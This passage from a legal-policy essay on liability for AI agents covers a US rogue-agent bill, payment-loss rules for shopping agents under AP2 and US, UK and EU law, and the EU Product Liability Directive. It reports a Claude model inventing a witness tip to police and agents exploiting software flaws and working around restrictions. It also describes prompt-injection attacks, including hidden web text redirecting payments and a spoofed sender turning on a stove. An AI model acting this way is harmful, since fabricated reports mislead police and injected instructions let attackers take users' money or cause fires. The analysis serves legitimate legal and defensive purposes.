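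Another objection is that the bill could discourage useful tests. Developers and governments need these tests to learn whether a model can break into computers before its release. But a company that can't afford to compensate outsiders harmed by its tests probably shouldn't run them on machines connected to the internet. Civil liability seems the better remedy for honest mistakes, with criminal penalties for people who ignore a known danger.

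The bill's prospects are uncertain. The senators had introduced it by October 1, 2026, the day after a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing on rogue agents, described in LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. It would still have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

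### An invented tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, another Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes an Anthropic report that says the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of these pages was about the murder and had a form for tips from the public. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description.

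In the security tests, a false input led an agent to do harm, whereas in this case an agent sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, who had to decide whether to act on it. The police filter marked the message as spam, so it never reached the centre that checks tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model had left the name and contact details blank. If it had invented those too, an investigator might have spent hours looking for a witness who didn't exist, or suspected someone who lived nearby.

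Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against dangers its author thought of. Software that let the model read pages but blocked it from sending anything would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had foreseen a murder inquiry.

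It is again hard to show that anyone had the mental state needed for a crime. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who sent the same tip would probably be guilty, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it until more than two months later.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Models had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands on outside servers and worked around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the four intrusions. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic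 turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Stan, US officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Senators at the September hearing had also pressed for more transparency.

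Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. The company found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. In July, it had taken only three days to notify the evaluation partner and the affected organisations after identifying the intrusions. If a rule had required companies to report within, say, three days of discovery, the police would have heard six days sooner. Shortening the other 72 days would require a rule that companies check what their agents have sent to outsiders, for example by reviewing every submitted form within a day.

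## Agent payments: who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

A shopping agent can lose its user's money to a fake shop while following its instructions exactly. Whether the user gets the money back depends more on how the agent paid than on who made the mistake. A credit card user can usually recover the money because the goods never arrived. With a bank transfer, recovery often depends on whether payment rules written before agents existed treat the payment as the user's own.

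Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular laptop. The agent finds it at what looks like a discount electronics shop and pays $1,200. The shop is fake and sends nothing. The facts could vary in four ways:

- *Within budget:* the user allowed up to $1,200, and the agent chose the fake shop by itself.
- *Over budget:* the user allowed only $800.
- *Hidden instruction:* the agent was about to buy from a genuine shop when hidden text on a web page sent it to the fake one.
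- *Stolen credentials:* a thief took the user's payment details and spent the money at the fake shop.

### How AP2's signed mandates work

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and payment companies proof of what a user had allowed an agent to buy. The proof consists of *mandates*, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the user is present, a purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

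1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The user reads the details there, approves them and signs.
3. The user's wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same purchase.
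5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same *hash*, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout. If someone changes the price or replaces the laptop, the code no longer matches. A bank that receives the Payment Mandate sees the payee, amount, payment method and hash, but not the basket. In a dispute, someone has to bring the two mandates together to show what the payment was for.

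### When the user is absent

A user who wants the agent to buy something later without asking again signs "open" mandates that set conditions for the purchase, such as limits on the goods, shops, amount and dates. The mandates also specify the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates, and the shop and the wallet provider compare them with the user's conditions. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one named shop for up to $200 within an hour. If a shop can't tell whether the conditions have been met, it can ask the user to approve the purchase.

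If the Payment Mandate sets an $800 limit, the wallet provider should refuse to pay $1,200 for the laptop. Limits on which shops the agent can buy from are less dependable, because the user can set them in two places. The shop itself checks the list of permitted shops in the Checkout Mandate, and a fake shop won't refuse its own sale. The wallet provider checks a separate list of permitted payees in the Payment Mandate, so only that list protects the user from a dishonest shop.

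### What the signatures prove

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signatures limit what a misled agent can do. They are good evidence that someone approved the terms on the trusted surface, that the shop offered a specific basket at a specific price, and that nobody altered either afterwards.

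A valid signature doesn't prove that the shop is genuine. A fraudster can sign a checkout for a laptop that doesn't exist, and the checkout can still pass every later check. AP2 relies on the shop's signature for "the integrity of the offering", but that signature shows only that the offer hasn't been altered.

The user's approval may also be less direct than it seems. In one version of AP2, the agent's provider shows the user the terms and then signs the mandate with its own key. The signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, so if the user denies having agreed, the main evidence comes from a company with an interest in the result.

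The protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss. Its designers offer the mandates as evidence for the card networks and leave dispute resolution outside the specification.

### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. Like AP2, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework records what the user authorised. Kaushik, the technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, says Mastercard developed the framework with Google. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals more with identifying the agent, which signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell it from a malicious bot.

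These schemes may converge. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, and PYMNTS reports that one of the alliance's working groups will draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. All the schemes do more to identify the agent and confirm its permission than to establish that the shop is honest. To guard against dishonest shops, the card networks rely on an older requirement that a shop have a bank or processor willing to accept card payments for it. That bank has a reason to check the shop, because it may have to cover refunds if the shop disappears.

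### US bank accounts and debit cards

Regulation E covers electronic payments from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits the consumer's loss if a payment was *unauthorised*, meaning that another person initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005* if the consumer "furnished" the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

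The rule is clearest when a thief has stolen the credentials. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a user who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, so the bank bears at least $1,150 of the $1,200. A user who reports later can lose up to $500 if the money left the account after those two days and the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the loss. Users must also report unauthorized payments that appear on a statement within 60 days, or they risk unlimited liability for payments made after that deadline.

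If the agent stays within its budget, the user has authorised the payment under Regulation E and bears the whole $1,200 loss. The regulation does not entitle the user to a refund merely because a shop failed to deliver, but a debit card user may still get the money back under the card network's rules.

When the agent exceeds its budget, the user probably also bears the whole $1,200, not just the $800 they approved. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the consumer allowed. A legal commentary on Mondaq reaches the same conclusion about an agent that goes beyond what its user intended. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

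A user cannot avoid the exception by arguing that software is not a "person", a term that CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits to human beings and organisations. A payment is unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it, so if the agent is merely a tool, the user made the payment. If the company running the agent made it, the exception applies because the user had furnished that company with access.

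A payment caused by a hidden instruction is harder to classify because a person, the criminal, caused it. The user can argue that the criminal initiated the payment through the agent and that the user never gave the criminal access to anything. The commentary partly supports this because it treats a payment as unauthorised if the person making it got the card or password by fraud. The bank would reply that the criminal never obtained the user's credentials and the agent used them with permission. The user's argument seems stronger where the criminal chose both the payee and the amount. However, Chargeflow, a company that sells software for disputed payments, found no federal guidance on the question as of November 2026.

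A signed AP2 limit would strengthen the user's position in the over-budget case. The agent would hold permission to spend up to $800 instead of a card number that could pay any amount, so the $1,200 payment could go through only if a wallet provider failed to enforce the limit. No court appears to have decided whether the payment would then be unauthorised. A user whose agent starts misbehaving should still tell the bank as well as the agent's provider, because the exception for furnished access ends only when the user notifies the bank.

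### Credit cards and chargebacks

Credit card users are much better protected because they can dispute a purchase that never arrived, even if they authorised it. Under another American rule, Regulation Z, a consumer generally has 60 days after the statement to dispute the charge in writing. The card issuer can then recover the $1,200 from the shop's bank through a *chargeback*, which reverses the payment. That bank can try to collect from the shop, but a fake shop has often emptied its account by then.

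The user should therefore recover the full $1,200 in the first three variants, whether or not the agent had authority. If a thief used the card, the law caps the user's loss at $50, and the major networks normally reduce it to zero. In that case the card issuer and the shop's bank divide the loss under network rules.

The fraudster can make a dispute harder by mailing a $5 computer mouse instead of the laptop and producing a delivery record. The user then has to prove that the shop sent the wrong item. AP2 would help because the shop would have signed a checkout that listed a laptop. The same records would make it harder for a user to claim, falsely or mistakenly, that they never approved a purchase.

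The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose newer payment systems without these protections. Card networks charge shops fees that help pay for chargebacks, and a cryptocurrency payment may involve neither the fees nor the chargebacks. AP2 already has a sample that uses cryptocurrency. If an agent saved $30 by paying for the laptop this way, the user could usually seek the $1,200 back only from the fraudster.

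### Business transfers

American businesses have fewer rights than consumers. Regulation E covers only personal accounts, so a wire transfer from a company generally falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws adopted by the states. The bank and its customer usually agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a confirmation code. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss, even if it never authorised the payment. To avoid the loss, it must prove, in effect, that the thief didn't get in through its own staff or systems.

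A company whose agent sends $1,200 to the fake shop would therefore probably lose the money in all three variants where its own agent pays. The agent passed the bank's checks using credentials the company had given it. Under the same rule, the company in the invoice example would probably bear its $50,000 loss. If the credentials were stolen, the result depends on where the thief got them. A company could ask its bank to make a signed spending limit part of the agreed procedure. If the bank then paid above the limit, it would have violated the procedure and would be much more likely to bear the loss.

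Companies that pay by card can often get a chargeback, although the statutory right to dispute undelivered goods covers only consumers. A card is therefore much safer than a wire for a first purchase from an unfamiliar supplier.

### UK and EU rules

British users have better protection for bank transfers. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into making a domestic transfer. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it splits the cost of the refund equally with the receiving bank. If the laptop cost £1,200, the user would lose at most £100 and each bank would pay at least £550. Customers who were grossly negligent lose this protection unless they are vulnerable.

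The rule may not cover a deceived agent, because it requires the fraudster to have deceived the consumer. If the user was asleep when the agent chose the shop and never saw it, the bank could argue that nobody deceived the user. The user could reply that the fraudster deceived them through the agent. The user has the better argument, because the rule is meant to make banks detect fraudsters' accounts, and those accounts are no harder to detect when the victim used an agent.

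A separate rule covers unauthorised payments and normally caps the user's loss at £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU. In both places, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. A record showing that somebody used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. So a user who signed an £800 limit has a stronger case against a £1,200 payment than an American would. The bank could still argue that the user had agreed to let the agent consent for them, or was grossly negligent in giving it access.

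A British victim of a hidden instruction could claim under either rule but could lose under both. If a court decided that the agent had consented for the user and that the fraudster had deceived only the agent, the payment would be authorised but would not qualify for reimbursement as a scam. The Treasury has opened a consultation on agentic payments, according to Chargeflow.

EU law gives no general right to reimbursement to someone who willingly pays a fake shop by bank transfer. In November 2025, legislators agreed on a new payments regulation that will require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the victim's bank. The regulation did not yet apply in late 2026, and it would not cover a fraudster posing as a laptop shop.

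Banks in the UK and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. This check can expose a fraudster who uses another person's account, but not one who opened an account in the fake shop's name. An agent needs instructions to stop if the names don't match, because the user may find it harder to get a refund if the agent ignores the warning.

British credit card users can also hold the card company liable, along with the shop, if the shop fails to deliver goods priced above £100 and up to £30,000. This usually requires a direct link between the user, the card company and the shop. An agent's provider might break that link if it took the user's money and paid the shop itself.

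The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each variant, with the price as 1,200 in the local currency.

| Variant | US bank transfer | US credit card | UK bank transfer | EU bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | User | Shop's bank | Both banks, if the rule covers a deceived agent | User |
| Over budget | Probably the user | Shop's bank | Unsettled; probably the user's bank if it ignored a signed limit | Unsettled; probably the user's bank if it ignored a signed limit |
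| Hidden instruction | Unsettled | Shop's bank | Unsettled; probably one or both banks | Unsettled |
| Stolen credentials | User's bank, except for $50 to $500 | Card issuer or shop's bank | User's bank, except for up to £35 | User's bank, except for up to €50 |

### How shopping agents behave at fake shops

In August 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart website and asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish. Guardio's test shows that an agent can fall for a fake shop even without hidden instructions, but a few runs on one product can't show how often this happens.

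Later that year, Microsoft researchers ran a larger test called *Magentic Marketplace*, in which customer agents dealt with business agents in a simulated market. Some of the businesses used false credentials, invented reviews or hidden instructions. When given hidden instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation in the test.

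These models are now old, and newer ones resist known hidden instructions much better, but that improvement may not carry over to fake shops. A model can learn to ignore an instruction to change the payee, but a good fake shop contains only the text a real shop would have. Even a human shopper often can't identify a fake from the page alone, so the agent needs outside evidence, such as the age of the web domain, complaints from other buyers or a link from the manufacturer's list of dealers.

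Sellers can also influence agents without lying. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent, without the user seeing the instruction, to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. If one of those shops turned out to be fake, the user would have a much stronger claim against the developer than if the agent had found the shop through an ordinary search.

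### Spending caps and merchant checks

A spending cap limits what a user can lose to fake shops only if someone tracks the payments made under it. Suppose the user signs a permission for one purchase of up to $1,200, and a hidden instruction makes the agent use it at three fake shops at once. If each payment is approved separately, the user could lose $3,600. AP2 forbids agents to reuse a permission this way, and its designers suggest that ordinary software should guard the agent's signing key. Wallet providers and networks may reject overlapping payments, but the rules don't require them to. A wallet provider that marks each single-use permission as used would prevent the reuse whatever the agent did.

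The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum single payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. A wallet provider that expected dollars would read a $1,200 cap, written in cents as 120,000, as $120,000. A signature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because nobody would have altered the number. Companies should test their caps with a payment just above the limit before relying on them.

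A list of permitted payees is the best protection against fake shops for routine purchases. A user who orders from the same five shops can list them, and the wallet provider will block payments to any other. The list is less useful when the user wants the agent to search the whole internet for a bargain. The wallet provider could then ask the user to approve the first payment to any new shop, and show the age of the shop's website and the name on its account. These requests would be rare enough for many users to read them.

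### The AI AGENT Act

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would regulate agents acting for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require large online platforms to let users delegate their access to agents, and the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill would also direct a federal standards body to identify or develop technical standards for limited, revocable permissions, much like AP2's mandates.

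The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft published in June, would require agents to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and keep real-time records. Terms of service could not remove these duties. An agent that paid $1,200 on an $800 budget would plainly have broken the user's directions. An agent that paid a convincing fake shop might not have broken any duty, if a careful person would have chosen the same shop.

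The bill still wouldn't settle who pays for the laptop. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't divide losses between users, sellers, platforms and providers, or say when an agent's act legally binds the user. It would make providers liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations and require them to take reasonable measures to prevent violations. The FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The agency might also be able to seek refunds, but it is unlikely to bring a case over one lost laptop.

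The draft's definition of an agent may also leave a gap. It covers software that a user authorises to deal with a platform with more than 50 million American customers, so it fits an agent fooled by a fake listing on a huge marketplace better than one fooled by a fake shop with its own website. A user who runs their own agent would also count as its provider, leaving no separate company to hold responsible.

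The Consumer Bankers Association thinks federal law is unlikely to change immediately and suggests that the industry could write private rules for everyone involved, as the card networks did. Such rules could assign the loss according to which check failed. The wallet provider would pay if it let a payment exceed a signed limit, the agent's provider would pay if a hidden instruction redirected its agent, and the shop's bank would pay if it had accepted a fake shop as a customer. The user would bear the loss only if they had approved the payment despite a clear warning. This would give each company a reason to improve the check it controls, though the agent's provider would probably charge more for its service.

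## The EU Product Liability Directive: strict liability for manipulated software

Payment rules determine who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster, but an agent that runs a home can also cause physical harm, such as by starting a fire. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes the manufacturer of defective software pay for such harm even if nobody was careless, and an attacker's crime doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The directive offers much less to people who lose only money.

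Suppose a family's agent reads their messages, controls their kitchen appliances and can pay bills. A stranger copies the mother's display name and tells the agent to turn on the electric stove while everyone is out. A shopping bag on the stove catches fire, and the kitchen burns.

### Where and when the directive applies

The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that first reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text set the start one day later, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. An agent on sale before that date stays under the old rules, but if an update changes it substantially, the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) treat it as newly supplied.

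A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by the same date. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

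In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a manufacturer under the directive itself, because a directive creates duties for private companies only through national law. Judges there must interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The victim may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Software as a product

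The directive's definition of a product includes software, and the European Union lists AI systems as an example. The definition covers an agent whether it runs on a device at home or on a server abroad, and whether the household bought it or subscribes to it.

The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't make the author of an email, a news story or a price list liable for errors in it. But a digital service that a product needs to work counts as part of the product if the manufacturer controls the service. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. If a heating agent overheats a house because its manufacturer's own weather feed reported −20°C instead of 20°C, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by pointing to the feed. It has a stronger defence if the false input came from an inbox that the family connected, because allowing a connection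 to another service doesn't by itself amount to controlling that service.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. A business that sold an agent like Ash as a household assistant could therefore owe substantial damages, even though a volunteer who contributed to the agent would owe nothing.

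### Who counts as the manufacturer

The family can choose among several companies:

| Company | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Liable as manufacturer |
| Shop that sells the agent under its own brand | Liable as manufacturer |
| Developer of the language model inside the agent | Liable as maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
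| Firm that substantially changes the agent and then supplies it | Liable as manufacturer of the changed agent |
| Importer or authorised representative | Liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU |
| Other sellers | Liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month |

If several of these companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This avoids the problem in *Agents of Chaos*, where five parties could each blame the other four. A company that uses a small software firm's component can agree with the firm not to recover the money from it, but the agreement doesn't affect the family's claim.

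Most deployers don't appear in the table. A care home is a manufacturer if it develops its own agent, but not if it buys one and uses it. Someone injured there by a purchased agent would need another legal basis to sue the home.

### When an agent that can be fooled is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what any particular person expected. A court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse and the effect of other connected products.

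The directive adds two factors that matter for agents, cybersecurity and continued learning. A vulnerability can make a product defective. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, even if the agent learned it after the sale. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't make an unsafe agent safe.

A manufacturer would argue that the public can't expect an agent that no message can fool, just as a door lock isn't defective merely because a skilled burglar can pick it. That argument has some force when the attacker has practised hundreds of times on a copy of the same agent, but it is weak when the attacker copied a display name, which a simple ID check would expose.

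The family can also base its claim on the design of the whole product. If the model resists 99.9% of false messages and 100,000 families each receive one, 100 stoves still come on in empty kitchens, and people don't accept that from a stove. The manufacturer could have required someone to press a button on the stove, or confirm on a registered phone, before it heated up. Either safeguard would have worked however the model responded to the message.

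A product isn't defective merely because a safer one appears later, so the family can't win just by showing that next year's model resists the same message.

### Getting the evidence

The family doesn't know why the agent obeyed, but the manufacturer probably has the records. Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For an agent, that could include the log of what it read and did, the results of the manufacturer's security tests, and reports of earlier attacks. The manufacturer may have to compile this material and present it so that a non-specialist can understand it.

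The disclosure order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also order the claimant to disclose evidence, so the family might have to hand over its messages and the agent's settings.

If a manufacturer withholds evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. This rule helps claimants less if the manufacturer never kept a log, because manufacturers only have to disclose evidence they have. But if another law required the product to keep a log, the lack of one can itself lead a court to presume a defect.

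### Presumptions that make proof easier

The family still has to prove that the agent was defective, that it suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. In five situations a court must presume part of this unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

| What has been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective |
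| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The agent was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

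The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The family could compare its stove to the bottle, but the manufacturer would answer that the agent carried out an instruction, as it was designed to do.

The last presumption is probably the most useful in claims involving AI. The recitals cite machine learning as a source of difficulty and say that claimants need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. They still have to show that a defect was likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly allows this, since it generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

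### The state-of-knowledge defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance as a defence.

This defence looks weak for agents that obey forged or hidden instructions. It applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and this one is well documented. Developers haven't solved the problem, but the defence doesn't cover known defects that nobody can fix.

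The manufacturer might do better by describing the defect more narrowly. Suppose that in 2028 an attacker hides instructions in a way that no researcher had imagined. The manufacturer would say that this particular vulnerability was undiscoverable. The family would say that the defect was the agent's ability to heat a stove because of an unverified message, which was obvious from the start. A court that accepted the family's description would probably reject the defence. The family's version seems better to me as a matter of safety engineering, but

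 the directive doesn't tell courts how broadly to define a defect.

Countries may also restrict or drop this defence. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith, while Germany excludes it only for genetic engineering products. The same fire could therefore lead to different results in the two countries.

### Updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it had supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects in software, updates and connected services that remain under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates still has control. An agent that runs on its developer's servers may therefore stay under the developer's control as long as anyone uses it.

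A missing update can also make the manufacturer liable. Suppose attackers discover in March that copying a display name fools the agent, the manufacturer could fix this in April, and the fire happens in June. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying the agent was safe when the family bought it in January. A manufacturer that leaves a dangerous vulnerability open has to pay for the resulting damage, even though the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. If the manufacturer sent the update and the family never installed it, the family may lose some or all of its compensation.

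The family has three years to sue, starting when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Its right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### The attacker's share of the blame

In a negligence case, a manufacturer can argue that the stranger's crime was a superseding cause. Article 13 of the directive rules out this defence when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. The European Union's example is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Even if a court thought the stranger 90% to blame for the fire, the manufacturer would owe the family full compensation. It could then try to recover the money from the stranger under national law.

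The family must still prove that the agent was defective. If the stranger had stolen the mother's unlocked phone and used it to confirm the instruction, the agent might have been as safe as anyone could expect, and the manufacturer would then owe nothing. Because Article 13 prevents the manufacturer from relying on the attacker's guilt, the dispute over defectiveness becomes more important.

A court could reduce the compensation if the family had been careless, for example if the parents had switched off a confirmation step despite a clear explanation of the danger. The manufacturer would probably also mention the bag on the stove, but people often leave things there, and a safe remote control should allow for it.

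### A fire and a €5,000 payment

The fire costs the family €38,000, to use invented figures:

| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | €30,000 | Yes, as damage to property |
| Stove, bought separately from the agent | €800 | Yes, as damage to property |
| Treatment for smoke inhalation | €2,000 | Yes, as personal injury |
| Hotel during repairs | €3,000 | Yes, as a financial loss that results from the property damage |
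| Recovering family photos from a burnt computer | €500 | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Laptop used only for work | €1,500 | No |
| The agent's own control unit | €200 | No, because it is the defective product |

If the agent was defective, the manufacturer owes the family €36,300. It may also owe compensation for pain and suffering, depending on national law. Its terms of service can't exclude or cap this liability, unlike the contracts that would probably have left PocketOS to bear most of its loss.

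Now suppose the stranger uses the same copied name to say that a builder needs a €5,000 deposit, and the agent sends the money. The stranger has exploited the same defect, and the family can prove it with the same log. But the manufacturer owes nothing under the directive, because nobody was injured and no property or data was destroyed. The €5,000 is *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that doesn't result from any such damage, and under the recitals it should not by itself trigger liability. The hotel bill is also a financial loss, but it isn't pure economic loss because it resulted from the damage to the kitchen.

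*Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, likewise states that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The family would have to rely on payment rules, its contract with the seller or national law. A term that limits liability may also be valid against these other claims, subject to consumer law.

The boundary can produce odd results for losses of the same size. If the agent sends €5,000 of cryptocurrency to a thief, the family gets no compensation under the directive because it has only lost money. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of the key to the cryptocurrency, the family can argue that the loss results from the destruction of private data, which the directive covers.

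Lawyers usually defend excluding pure economic loss by arguing that such losses can spread without limit. If one vulnerability let attackers take €5,000 from each of a million customers, a manufacturer liable for those losses would owe €5 billion, and few insurers would accept that risk. But the exclusion gives manufacturers less incentive to protect customers' money than their physical property, even though fraudsters are far more interested in the money.

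Only people can claim under the directive, so businesses cannot recover either kind of loss. PocketOS could not have claimed even if Railway had never recovered its database. The man Ash accused in its emails could not claim for damage to his reputation, though he might have a claim if the accusation had caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

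The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. It places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of energy networks, as well as in some regulated products such as medical devices. Three of these duties concern false inputs:

- Developers must make the system accurate and robust, including against errors in its surroundings and against inputs that attackers design to mislead it.
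- Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it. Those people must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.
- Deployers that control the input data must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The duty on input data requires only that the data be relevant and representative, so a forged invoice that looks like every other invoice satisfies it. The robustness duty covers deliberate deception, and it falls on developers.

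These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers approved changes in June meant to simplify compliance. Under the amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and energy networks, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

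After those dates, a breach could help an injured person prove that a product was defective. Suppose an AI system manages safety in a town's heating network, an attacker feeds it false pressure readings, and a pipe bursts and scalds a resident. If the resident shows that the system lacked the required protection against manipulated inputs, the court must presume that it was defective, and the manufacturer would have to prove that it wasn't. If the heating company failed to supervise the system, that wouldn't make the product defective, but it could support a negligence claim against the company.

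The family with the burnt kitchen would probably gain little, since most household agents aren't high-risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to help them. It sets security requirements for connected products in general, and breaching those requirements could lead to the same presumption. The Act's main duties are due to apply from December 11, 2027.

### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

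In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it that October.

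Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out. These include most claims against deployers, claims by businesses, and claims for the €5,000. In these claims, the victim has to prove carelessness and causation without the product directive's presumptions.

The results can differ sharply between countries. French law in principle compensates any loss that someone's fault causes, including a purely financial one. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim. No German court appears to have decided whether the AI Act's duties qualify. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove in both countries, but it wouldn't have changed which losses they compensate, so a German family might still not have recovered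 its €5,000.

### The dispute over wider liability

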